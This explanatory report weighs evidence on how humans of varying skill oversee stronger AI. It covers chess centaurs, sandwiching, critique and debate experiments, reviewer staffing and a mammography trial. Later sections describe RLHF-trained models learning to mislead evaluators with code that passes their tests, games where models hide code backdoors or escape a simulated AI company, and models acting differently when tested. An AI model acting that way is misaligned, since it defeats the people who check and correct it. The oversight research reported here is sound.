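The type of task explains why novices did well in customer support and badly when they had to choose an IT fix, but not why general practitioners failed to catch up when the AI was always right, or why the IT veterans gained nothing from a tool they were best able to judge. Whether people accept a correct answer depends on what they know, how much they trust the tool and what they expect to happen if it is wrong. Showing the tool's accuracy and the steps it was about to take might have helped both beginners and veterans in the IT experiment, but Allen and Choudhury did not test this.

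These comparisons sorted people by years of experience, job title, past performance or self-ratings, not by whether they were more or less accurate than the AI. In the chest X-ray competition, the AI did better than the radiologists on six of the 14 signs and worse on another six, so the typical radiologist was junior to the AI on some signs and senior on others. An average gain for "juniors" across all 14 signs mixes cases where they should have followed the AI with cases where they should have corrected it.

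## What chess shows about experts working with a stronger machine

Chess players began using engines, programs that analyse positions and recommend moves, before those engines could beat the best humans. They still use them now that no human can compete. Chess therefore provides a long record of what people can add to a machine as it overtakes them. Players use the word "centaur" for a human who chooses moves with an engine's help.

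### Elo ratings and the rise of engines

Chess measures skill with Elo ratings, which go up when a player does better than expected and down when the player does worse. If players A and B have ratings *A* and *B*, then:

expected score of player A = 1 / (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400))

A win in chess scores one point and a draw half a point. A player rated 200 Elo points above an opponent should average about 0.76 points a game. Some of that comes from draws, so the player's chance of winning is below 76%. Some researchers have used the Elo scale to model people overseeing a stronger AI.

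Engines overtook ordinary players long before they overtook champions. Collins reports in *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking* that the former world champion estimated machines were ahead of all but the top 5% of humans by 1977. In 1983 the computer Belle reached master level, with a US rating of 2,250, but the best humans were still far better. Kasparov (2010) recalled in *The Chess Master and the Computer* that he played 32 computers at once in 1985 and beat them all.

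Kasparov beat IBM's Deep Blue in 1996 and lost the rematch in 1997. In 2003 he tied two matches against programs running on ordinary commercial servers. The Los Angeles Times covered the second in *Chess Match Ends in Tie*. By June 2005 Michael Adams, Britain's top player, was losing 2.5–0.5 halfway through a match with Hydra, a purpose-built chess computer (ChessBase, 2005). He lost the match 5.5–0.5.

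The engines that people used in tournaments over the following decade had an average rating of 3,155, and today's best engines are stronger. The highest human rating is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, reached in 2014. By the formula, Carlsen at his peak would score about 17% against an engine rated 3,155, though the comparison is loose because engine ratings come mainly from games against other engines.

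For more than 25 years, computers were better than most chess players but not clearly better than the best. Most players were like the junior reviewers in this report, and a few were like the senior ones.

### Kasparov and Topalov at León

Kasparov proposed that people and computers play as partners, and tried it in June 1998 in León, Spain, against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov. Each had a PC running chess software. The match ended 3–3, with two wins each and two draws (Hartston 1998, in the newspaper column *Chess*). Kasparov had just beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers (Hartston 1998, in an earlier *Chess* column).

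Kasparov's explanation was that the computer had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics, the short forcing sequences in which one oversight loses a game, because both players could now avoid such oversights. If he was right, this is another case where assistance narrowed the gap between two people by helping most with what the weaker one did worse.

But the evidence comes from only ten games. Suppose Kasparov's chances in every game, with or without a computer, were 45% for a win, 40% for a draw and 15% for a loss. He would still fail to win a six-game match about 23% of the time. The players also had an hour each at León, compared with 25 minutes in the earlier match, and the extra time alone could have reduced Topalov's mistakes.

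The following year at León, Viswanathan Anand beat the former world champion Anatoly Karpov 5–1, with both players again using computers. A columnist in The Independent had never seen anyone operate the software as fast as Anand, while Karpov was much less comfortable with it. Anand was also the higher-ranked player by then, so we can't tell from the score how much of his win came from skill with the software and how much from skill at chess.

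### The amateurs who won in 2005

In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, which allowed any combination of people and computers. Several grandmasters entered with powerful machines, but two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won using three ordinary computers. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives their US ratings as 1685 and 1398. In the final they beat the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov and a partner rated above 2600 by 2.5–1.5. Without computers, a player rated 1685 should score about one point in 200 games against someone rated 2600.

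Kasparov concluded that a "weak human + machine + better process" beat both a strong computer and a strong human with a computer and a worse process. The winners described their process in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually picked three or fewer candidate moves, either from experience or because the engines agreed on them. Each partner investigated different moves. When one found a promising line, they examined it together and compared the engines' assessments, mainly those of Shredder 8 and Fritz 8.

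They won one game in the final and drew the other three. In the game they won, they chose an opening that Stephen had tested in hundreds of games on the site's server for engines, and correctly guessed that Dobrov would follow the opening's best-known line. Stephen had a strong sixteenth move ready from a correspondence game he had found months earlier. Later, almost every engine ranked a quiet pawn move first. The pair moved their queen instead, reasoning that Dobrov would have to misplace his own queen to carry out his plan.

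They won, but the pawn move might have won too, so the result doesn't show that overruling the engines helped. The pair also admitted that they nearly lost an earlier match because they couldn't resolve a complicated position in time. One narrow tournament victory is weak evidence that their process was generally better than the grandmasters'.

Kasparov's formula also understates the winners' expertise. Their ratings measured how well they played alone, but they also knew how each engine tended to misjudge certain positions. Stephen had a master's degree in statistics and worked as a database administrator. An organisation that gave their written procedure to two other amateurs might not get the same results.

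Later tournaments in the series suggest that knowledge of engines mattered. An entry based on Hydra won the next one, and Vasik Rajlich, who wrote the leading engine Rybka, won two others.

### Does chess skill predict success with an engine?

*Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) follows 112 players through ordinary chess, centaur chess, and engine chess, using data from many tournaments between 2000 and 2017. In engine chess, the program plays by itself, but a person selects and tunes it beforehand.

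| | Ordinary chess | Centaur chess | Engine chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games in the main analysis | 4,929 | 905 | 122 |
| Games drawn | 39% | 54% | 77% |
| Average length, counting each player's turns | 80 | 100 | 140 |

In ordinary chess, an extra 183 rating points raised a player's chance of winning by about 22 percentage points. This effect largely disappeared in centaur and engine chess. The published coefficients for centaur games show that higher-rated players still lost slightly less often and higher-rated opponents were still slightly harder to beat, but both effects were less than a quarter of their size in ordinary chess.

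A player's past results in centaur chess predicted later ones much better. A record one standard deviation better raised the chance of winning a centaur game by 7.6 percentage points. Past centaur results had no clear relationship with ordinary chess ability. Krakowski and colleagues also found background information on 12 of the 20 tournament winners. Ten had studied computing or data science and worked in those fields. Only six had an official chess rating, and their average was 1,994, just below the US federation's "expert" standard.

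Some of this could reflect who chose to take part. The average rating of centaur players fell from 2,462 in 2005 to 1,928 in 2014 as stronger players left, but the results held when Krakowski and colleagues looked only at 2005 to 2008, before most of that decline. A more serious problem is that their listed controls omit the speed of each player's computer. Someone with a fast machine would keep doing well for reasons that have little to do with skill.

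The players in the study had an average rating of about 1,800, more than 1,300 points below their engines. Nearly all, if not all, were weaker than their engines, so it isn't surprising that a 183-point difference between two such players mattered little. The study therefore can't show that expertise is unimportant when an AI is still weaker than some of its reviewers. It also compared centaurs with each other, each using their own engine, so it doesn't show how much any of them improved on the engine alone.

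### Correspondence chess

Correspondence players can spend days on a move, and the international federation lets them use engines. If people could still add anything to an engine's play, they would have the most time to do it in correspondence chess.

Before strong engines, the best correspondence chess players won by wide margins. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* reports that Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship, in the 1960s, with 12 more wins than losses, three points ahead of the field. As late as 1996, its author won a North American event with nine more wins than losses.

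In the 32nd world championship, by contrast, which Jon Edwards won in 2022, nobody except the last-placed player won or lost more than two games, according to *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, a discussion on the US Chess forum. One forum member checked a couple of that player's defeats with the engine Stockfish and found that the final positions were even. Those losses probably had a cause outside the game, such as illness or running out of time.

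Better play tends to produce more draws even without engines. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) reports that 75% of the games in the 1886 world championship match had a winner, compared with under 25% of the slow games in Carlsen's five title matches. In correspondence chess, the engine's move is now nearly always good enough to hold the draw, so a human has almost nothing to correct. This is an extreme case of useful correction becoming harder as the machine improves.

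A draw can also hide a human player's contribution, because a player who spotted a rare engine mistake and saved the game gets the same half-point as one who copied every engine move. A tournament would have to enter the same engines without human partners to tell the two apart.

### What people added, and for how long

In centaur teams, which pair a person with an engine, people at first contributed better judgement about moves. In 2002 the world champion Vladimir Kramnik won two games against the program Deep Fritz by building long-term advantages that were too far ahead for the program's search to find. A person in a centaur team could use the same understanding to overrule an engine's plan. That understanding probably lost most of its value once engines learned to judge positions themselves. DeepMind's AlphaZero, a self-taught neural-network engine, beat the engine Stockfish in laboratory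 tests in 2017, and Stockfish added a neural network in 2020.

Choosing between engines helped players while the engines had different weaknesses. Krakowski and colleagues found no particular engine that won more games, but players who had used a greater number of engines lost fewer. This advantage was hard to keep because leading engines quickly adopted each other's advances and several of the best were free.

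People also directed the search. An engine that stops searching at a certain depth can miss what happens one move later, and the 2005 winners listed getting around this "horizon effect" among their strengths. A person could play a few moves down a promising line and make the engine search again from there. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, while a later version of Stockfish examined about 60 million and played far better. Engines had become much better at selecting which positions to examine, which the amateurs had been doing by hand.

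Human skill at opening preparation may have stayed useful the longest alongside stronger engines, because it depends on guessing what a particular opponent will do. It loses value when the opponent can spend days checking a surprise opening with an engine.

The end of any of these contributions is hard to date, and informed people disagreed about it at the time. In 2013 the economist Tyler Cowen and others doubted that centaurs had much advantage over engines. Kasparov still believed in 2017 that a good operator with an engine could beat the best machines. In a large freestyle tournament that year, an engine finished first and the best centaur third.

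### Engine advice for weaker players

Very little recent research directly tests how engine advice affects players of different ratings. In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) classified 84 studies of chess from 2023 onwards and found only seven that measured whether humans and AI complement each other, none of them on language models.

An engine's best move may be a bad move for a person, because it might work only if the player follows it with six precise moves. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) concludes that engines often recommend sequences that most players, particularly non-experts, cannot follow.

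*Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) proposes choosing advice based on how the person will probably continue, instead of assuming perfect play. The method worked in simulations using a model of human players. The researchers then ran an experiment with 20 people recruited through chess clubs, too few to show much about how the benefit changes with rating. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024) similarly aims for an AI that leaves positions a weaker partner could take over at any point. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026) simulates a cheat who gets a fixed number of moves from a very strong engine, but both players are engines, so the simulation leaves out any difficulty a human would have in following up those moves.

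The closest evidence on skill comes from Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances. *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (2024) describes a system that suggested moves and messages during play. Its advice improved results for novices and experienced players, but experienced players were less inclined to take it.

### How well the comparison fits oversight

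The 2005 winners show that people who know where a stronger machine goes wrong can improve on its play, at least for a while. Chess players can learn a machine's weaknesses unusually quickly because every game has a clear result and a stronger engine can check each move afterwards. Radiologists seldom get such quick or complete feedback.

A centaur also has a different goal from a reviewer. It only has to beat an opponent, and some of the amateurs' most useful work, such as predicting which opening line Dobrov would choose, has no equivalent in checking a report. Many chess positions also have several good moves, so replacing the engine's choice often does no harm, whereas replacing a correct diagnosis usually does.

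A chess engine has no aims beyond the game and no reason to mislead its user. Its mistakes may be hard to see, but they don't come from training for human approval, as a language model's can. If an AI were deliberately concealing something, learning its usual weaknesses might help very little, because it could behave differently when it expected to be checked.

In other respects, chess may understate what people can contribute. The engine and the human both see the whole board, so the human never has information that the engine lacks. Krakowski and colleagues contrast this with the perfume industry, where AI has taken over part of the work of designing fragrances but can't smell them or predict the emotions they will trigger. A doctor who has examined the patient, or an engineer who knows why a customer needs an odd-looking feature, may have a similar advantage and could keep making useful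 corrections long after a chess player would have nothing to add.

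## Helping less expert reviewers judge a stronger AI

Someone who checks an AI's medical or legal answers may never find out whether the answers were good, which makes it hard to know whether a tool meant to help reviewers works. Researchers get around this with sandwiching, in which reviewers who know less than the model check its answers, and people who know more than the model then grade the reviewers' conclusions.

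This work is part of scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems that may be better at a task than their supervisors.

### How sandwiching works

A sandwiching experiment has four steps:

1. Researchers choose a task that a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts.
2. They ask ordinary people, the non-experts, to get reliable results from the model.
3. The non-experts use the method of help that the experiment is testing, such as questioning the model or reading a second model's criticisms. They can't consult the experts or anything the experts have written.
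4. Once the non-experts are satisfied, the experts score the result and compare it with what their own supervision would have achieved.

The model is more capable than the junior reviewers, who are non-experts, but less capable than the senior reviewers, who are experts. The closer a method of help brings the junior reviewers' results to the senior reviewers' results, the better the method is.

Ajeya Cotra (2021) proposed the idea in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, using medical advice as an example. GPT-3, then OpenAI's language model, had trained on far more medical text than most people ever read, but by default it wrote like a random internet user. The challenge was for people with no medical training to get good advice from it without asking a doctor. Cotra saw this as practice for a time when models outperform every human expert and nobody can grade their answers.

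One commenter on Cotra's post was doubtful, because businesses have had a similar problem for centuries. An owner who knows what a contract should achieve but knows no law has to rely on a lawyer who doesn't know the owner's aims. The commenter expected an owner who was also a legal expert to get a much better contract. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) addresses a similar case, in which a non-expert works with a model on a product requirements document but can't fully specify or check what it should contain.

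### The first experiment

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports the first test, which used a chat model built by Anthropic. Participants answered multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, many of which need specialist knowledge. They also answered questions from QuALITY about short stories of around 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit that was too short to read the whole story. Their only help was the model, which they could question however they liked.

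| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, using the best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Weighted vote of people with the model | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People using the model did better than either people or the model alone. They asked it for individual facts before asking for an answer, posed each option as a separate true-or-false question, and requested quotations they could find in the story.

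The table covers only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth person from each task because these two scored 84% and 89% without the model's help, which made them senior to it. Participants also saw the right answer after every question, which real overseers wouldn't. Even when their combined vote on an exam question reached maximum confidence, it was right only 81% of the time.

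### A less hopeful follow-up

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed those conversations. On the exam questions, people who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. This may be because harder questions led to longer conversations, but it also fits a simple strategy of answering if you know and otherwise copying the model. People using that strategy can score higher than either they or the model would alone, without ever catching the model in a mistake. This works only if people know some things the model doesn't, so the advantage shrinks as models learn more.

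Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which prior knowledge would help less. They gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew that the model, an older one from OpenAI, was usually but not always right. It had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly.

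People scored 55% alone and 71% after talking to the model, which scored 75%, so they would have done better to copy its answers. They correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions the model got wrong, a correction rate (*c*) of about 38%. Their overall score implies that they overrode about 18% of its right answers (*w*). A reviewer improves on an AI with 75% accuracy only if *c* is more than three times *w*, and here it was only about twice *w*.

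Even that correction rate overstates how effective their questioning was. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation. People drew out a contradiction or pieced together the answer from the model's responses in only 40 cases, about a fifth of all the model's errors.

Looking things up didn't reliably help either. In a second study, people researched long answers from GPT-4 online, some with the model's guidance on what to check and some without. Both groups became more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones.

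### Critique

In critique, a model lists possible flaws in a piece of work, and the reviewer decides which are real. This should suit junior reviewers because it gives them specific claims to test about flaws they might otherwise overlook. For example, it is easier to confirm that a program crashes on an empty list than to think of trying one.

The best-known example is CriticGPT, which OpenAI described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). To create its training examples, contractors inserted bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had just found it. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

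Jain and colleagues note in their Google DeepMind paper that CriticGPT did better than individual human reviewers, but people working with it could not outperform CriticGPT alone. A critic that searches more thoroughly also reports more bugs that don't exist, and people were still useful here because they passed on fewer of these than CriticGPT produced by itself.

A reviewer needs enough skill to do that filtering. A junior who believes every criticism will correct more of the AI's errors but also spoil more of its right answers, so *c* and *w* both rise. Whether the junior's edits help overall depends as much on the critic's false alarms as on the bugs it finds.

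### Debate

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a less informed judge picks the winner. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose, so a judge who couldn't find the flaw alone will recognise it when the opposing model points it out.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested debate between people. The debaters had read a story, and a judge who hadn't read it had to answer a question about it. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after hearing from a single "consultant" who argued for one answer. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as the debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. The paper also found that more capable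 consultants made judges less accurate, because judges agreed with them more often.

But the consultant in these experiments argued for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agreed would score only 50%. This made blind trust look much worse than it would in most workplaces. If a real AI gives the answer it rates most likely, and that answer is right 90% of the time, a judge who always agrees scores 90%, and debate would have to beat that.

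Recchia and colleagues tested this more realistic case. Half of their participants read the model's arguments for both answers before talking to it. They reached 73% accuracy, compared with 69% for the others, but their overall improvement was not significantly larger. The arguments did help on questions the model had got wrong. Participants who read them moved less toward the model's answer, which reduces over-reliance but can also lead people to reject good advice.

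Xu and colleagues tested short explanations of an AI's two most likely answers and found nearly the opposite effect, with a clear benefit only where the AI was right. Their test used a different format and only low-confidence questions, so the two results don't contradict each other. Still, neither suggests that hearing both sides reliably helps people catch errors without some drawback.

The story experiments may also make debate look better suited to junior reviewers than it is. According to Jain and colleagues, research so far shows that debate helps when the debaters have information that the judge lacks, and does little otherwise. The experiments create this gap by hiding the story from the judge. A trainee radiologist usually has the same scan as the specialist but lacks the skill to read it, and a debater can't supply that skill by pointing to part of the scan.

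### Helping people where they add something

Selective rating assistance means finding the cases where people do better than the AI and helping them with those. In the DeepMind fact-checking study, these cases were the 280 sentences, out of 1,918, on which the AI was least confident. Jain and colleagues then divided raters, some of whom had taken part in the first round, into ten groups. One group worked without help, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output.

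| What raters saw | Right overall | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67% | 71% | 62% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73% | 79% | 64% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 70% | 86% | about 45% |
| Two full reports arguing opposite sides | 65% | – | – |

The 45% in the third row is unpublished but follows from the other numbers. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did best when the AI was right, but far worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Raters who saw only the search results and quotations could use the AI's research without being swayed by its conclusion. They did better than unaided raters when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong.

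Debate did not help here, but nobody had trained the model to argue both sides. Raters in the debate group also had twice as much text to read as those in any other group, and many may have ignored it as a result.

When a larger group used the evidence-only version, their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Combining those votes with the AI's verdicts on all the other sentences brought overall accuracy to 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when the raters were unaided. Some of that gain may have come from practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part again.

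By the third round, practice had raised unaided raters' accuracy on the full set of sentences from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the evidence no longer helped them. An organisation that designs help for juniors therefore has to keep checking whether it still helps them. Offering raters a bonus of an hour's pay for accurate work didn't stop them from following the AI's wrong verdicts.

Few of these methods seem to be used outside research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

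### When training rewards convincing mistakes

One objection to all these methods is that an AI's errors may become harder to spot than they are in experiments, because training on people's approval can reward errors that look right.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, using automatic stand-ins for human raters. They then asked people to judge answers the models gave before and after training. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer about a story, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program.

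| Task | Wrong answers people approved before training | Wrong answers people approved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, rewarded by a model of general user preferences | 47% | 70% |
| Stories, rewarded by a model of judges on this task | 41% | 65% |
| Programs | 30% | 48% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the answers were hardly more correct. The share of faulty programs that the students noticed fell from 70% to 52%, even though they spent slightly longer on each program and wrote more tests.

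A pilot study found that people mostly checked code with a few simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. The trained model wrote tangled programs that passed the tests people thought of and failed others. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set. The untrained model's attempt was more readable and passed 58%, but it often failed the evaluator's first test.

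Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reply in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training set-up made misleading answers almost inevitable. The code cut the stories so short that about 87% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model was given none of the story, so it could reward only how plausible an argument sounded. When Chandna and colleagues gave the full stories to the reward model and a newer language model, accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again, the newer model learned little, but accuracy no longer fell as reward rose.

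*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* repeats only one of the three settings and none of the tests on people. It accepts that training on human feedback can create a motive to mislead, but doubts that this experiment shows whether standard training has that effect, or how strongly. In a response printed with the paper, Wen's team say that cutting long texts is common in popular training software. They withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, because busy people can't check a long document for every answer.

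That defence makes the experiment a better guide to training with rushed or poorly informed reviewers than to training in general. It also suggests giving the people or models who provide the reward enough information to check the answer. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, wrong answers misled people far less often.

Critics and debaters might also expose convincing errors, but Wen and colleagues note that researchers have seldom tested them on such errors. A critic trained on approval could learn to report convincing bugs that don't exist. The experiment also didn't compare more and less skilled evaluators, so it doesn't show how much better a senior reviewer would have done.

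### How success depends on the difference in skill

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how well oversight will work as the overseen system gets further ahead of its overseer. They model oversight as a game between a "Guard", which tries to catch bad behaviour, and a "Houdini", which tries to get away with it. Each has a rating on the Elo scale used in chess, and the difference between the two ratings gives the Guard's chance of winning. A Guard rated 400 points below the Houdini wins about 9% of the time.

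These ratings measure skill at one game, which doesn't always increase with general ability. In the model, small improvements in general ability don't make a system better at the game if it remains below some minimum. Above that minimum, each extra point of general ability adds a fixed amount of skill at the game, until the system plays as well as possible. This amount can differ between the two roles.

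Engels and colleagues estimated these relationships by having language models play four games. They then calculated how often oversight would succeed if the AI being overseen were 400 points ahead of its overseer in general ability.

| Game | What the Houdini does | Successful oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Argues before the Guard, who is the judge | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Hides among five villagers and eliminates them | 13.5% |
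| Backdoor Code | Hides a flaw in a working program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Tries to escape from a simulated AI company | 9.4% |

Debate did best because more capable debaters were no better at fooling the judge, while more capable judges were better at finding the truth. In Backdoor Code, a more capable Guard did only slightly better, while a more capable Houdini did much better. If the same were true of people, a company would gain a lot by hiring a more skilled judge for debates and much less by hiring a more skilled person to look for backdoors. Even in debate, though, oversight failed almost half the time.

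These rates allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next, but a chain may not help much. Take a game in which a Guard has a 200-point advantage over an equally capable Houdini, and suppose the Houdini is 500 points ahead in general ability. If ability counts equally for both, the Guard is 300 points behind and wins 15% of the time. With one intermediate overseer, each Guard is only 50 points behind and wins 43% of the time, but both have to win, which happens 18% of the time. With two intermediate overseers, all three Guards win 16% of the time.

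No people took part in these games, so an employer can't use the percentages to predict how a junior reviewer would perform. The games were also simplified. The hidden flaws were often obvious to humans, and stronger models did better mainly because more of their backdoors worked, not because they hid them better. In the debates, the two sides argued against each other, but advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.

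### When no expert is better than the model

Sandwiching requires someone who can mark the answers. Once a model outperforms every available expert, researchers can still measure whether non-experts agree with the experts, but agreement might only mean that both missed the same mistake. Jain and colleagues expect reliable answers to become harder to collect for this reason, and note that some subjects, such as moral reasoning, may already lack them.

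Cotra proposes gathering evidence beforehand. If the same kind of help works in many fields and for people at several skill levels, there is no particular reason for it to stop working when the model moves from just below the best expert to just above. This is a reasonable assumption for a small step but a much weaker one for a large step, since oversight in the games studied by Engels and colleagues succeeded less often as the overseen system got further ahead.

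Sandwiching also provides little evidence about a model that behaves well because it can tell it is being tested. Cotra acknowledged this weakness, but thought milder forms of this behaviour would probably appear first and give researchers something to study.

Experts who can't give the right answer may still be able to rule out a wrong one. A heart specialist might not know what is causing a patient's symptoms, but be sure it isn't the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses such judgements to evaluate and train AI systems. Suppose every question has four options, and a specialist rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. A model that is wrong 30% of the time will choose the ruled-out option about 10% of the time. Researchers who observe that 10% can multiply it by three to estimate the model's error rate without knowing any of the right answers.

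The estimate depends on the assumption that specialists rule out wrong options at random. If they mostly reject the obviously wrong ones, which the model never chooses, the model will look more accurate than it is.

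## Deciding which reviewer sees which case

Senior reviewers are usually scarce, so an organisation has to choose which of the AI's answers they read. It also has to decide whether juniors who disagree with the AI may overrule it or only escalate, which means passing the case to a more skilled reviewer.

### Staffing 1,000 cases

Suppose an AI answers 1,000 cases and gets 900 right, and the two hypothetical reviewers from the break-even calculation are available to check its answers. The senior reviewer corrects 50% of the AI's errors but changes 2% of its right answers to wrong ones. The junior reviewer corrects 15% of the errors and changes 5% of the right answers to wrong ones.

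The comparison rests on some further assumptions:

- Each reviewer's two rates stay the same whichever cases they read.
- Juniors who may only escalate flag exactly the cases they would otherwise have changed.
- Seniors decide 90% of the flagged cases correctly.
- The 200 answers in which the AI is least confident include 60 of its 100 errors.
- All errors do equal harm.

| Arrangement | Junior reads | Senior reads | Right answers |
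|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| Juniors read everything and may overrule | 1,000 | 0 | 870 |
| Juniors read everything and may only escalate | 1,000 | 60 | 909 |
| Seniors read the 200 least confident answers | 0 | 200 | about 927 |
| Seniors read everything | 0 | 1,000 | 932 |

When juniors may only escalate cases, they flag 15 of the AI's errors and 45 of its right answers. Seniors get 54 of these 60 cases right. The AI's answers stand in the other 940 cases, and 855 of them are right, so 909 of the 1,000 final answers are right.

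On those 60 cases, the AI's answers were right 45 times and the juniors' own answers would have been right at most 15 times, so the juniors should not overrule the AI. But it may still be useful for them to escalate the cases where they object, because a quarter of the answers they object to are errors, compared with a tenth of all the AI's answers. Their objections therefore help show which cases a senior should review.

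Similarly, beginners in Allen and Choudhury's IT support experiment could tell that the problems they left for someone else were hard, even though they couldn't solve them.

Seniors who read the 200 least confident answers correct 30 errors and make wrong changes to about three right answers. If they also read the other 800, they would correct 20 more errors but make wrong changes to about 15 more right answers, a net gain of only about five.

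### Changing the assumptions

Escalation beats the AI alone only if the seniors get more than 45 of the 60 flagged cases (75%) right. If they corrected the AI's wrong answers and spoiled its right ones at their usual rates, they would get about 52 right, and the total number of correct answers would be 907.

The fourth arrangement depends on how well the AI's confidence identifies its errors. In the DeepMind fact-checking study, the least confident 15% of the AI's verdicts included about 47% of its errors, so finding 60% of them in a fifth of the cases is plausible. But Xu and colleagues found that the AI's confidence on deception questions was no better than chance at identifying errors. If that were true here, the 200 cases would include only about 20 errors, and the total would fall from 927 to 906. Cases that are hard for the AI may also be hard for people. If seniors could correct only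 30% of the errors in the original 200 cases, the total would be about 915.

Choosing the right cases matters more as the AI improves. If the AI were right on 980 cases, the same seniors would lower the total by reading everything, as the break-even calculation showed. If they read only the 200 least confident answers, they would raise the total to about 982, provided those answers still included 60% of the errors. Escalation could now lower the total, because juniors would flag three errors and 49 right answers. Seniors who got 90% of those 52 cases right would get about 47, two fewer than the AI.

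Whether juniors should be able to overrule the AI can also depend on the case. In the original example, the junior's edits start to do harm when the AI is right 75% of the time, but it is right on only 70% of its 200 least confident answers. Letting juniors overrule it only on those answers would add about two right answers overall. An organisation can redo all these calculations with its own figures, using planted errors to estimate the rates.

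### A trial with 105,915 women

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram. The Swedish trial Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) tested whether an AI could pick out the mammograms that needed two readers.

A computer randomly assigned each woman to AI-supported screening or to ordinary double reading. In the AI group, software called Transpara rated each examination's cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists saw every score. For scores of 8 or more, they could also see marks on suspicious areas, but only after first reading the examination without them.

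The risk scores separated the examinations sharply. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues reported the results for the first 39,996 women in the AI group. The table leaves out 306 women whose examinations the software couldn't score.

| AI risk score | Radiologists | Examinations | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | One | 30,464 | 6 |
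| 8 or 9 | One | 6,351 | 30 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 |

About 7% of the examinations therefore received a second reading, and they included 85% of the cancers that radiologists found. Among examinations that scored 1 to 7, radiologists had to read about 5,000 to find one cancer.

Two papers report results for all 105,915 women: *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

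| | AI-supported screening | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% less reading in the AI group and found 29% more cancers, without a significant rise in false alarms. Lång and colleagues estimated that the reduced reading for the first 80,000 women saved 4.6 months of one radiologist's time, at 50 examinations an hour.

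Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose between screenings, or within two years of the last one, after screening found nothing. They are the trial's main test of whether less reading meant more missed cancers. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reported 12% fewer interval cancers, but that could easily be chance. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gave the difference as 0.21 fewer per 1,000 women, with a plausible range from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers, and the results ruled out an increase of more than about 18%. The trial is therefore good evidence that the arrangement is not much worse than double reading, but weak evidence that it prevents interval cancers.

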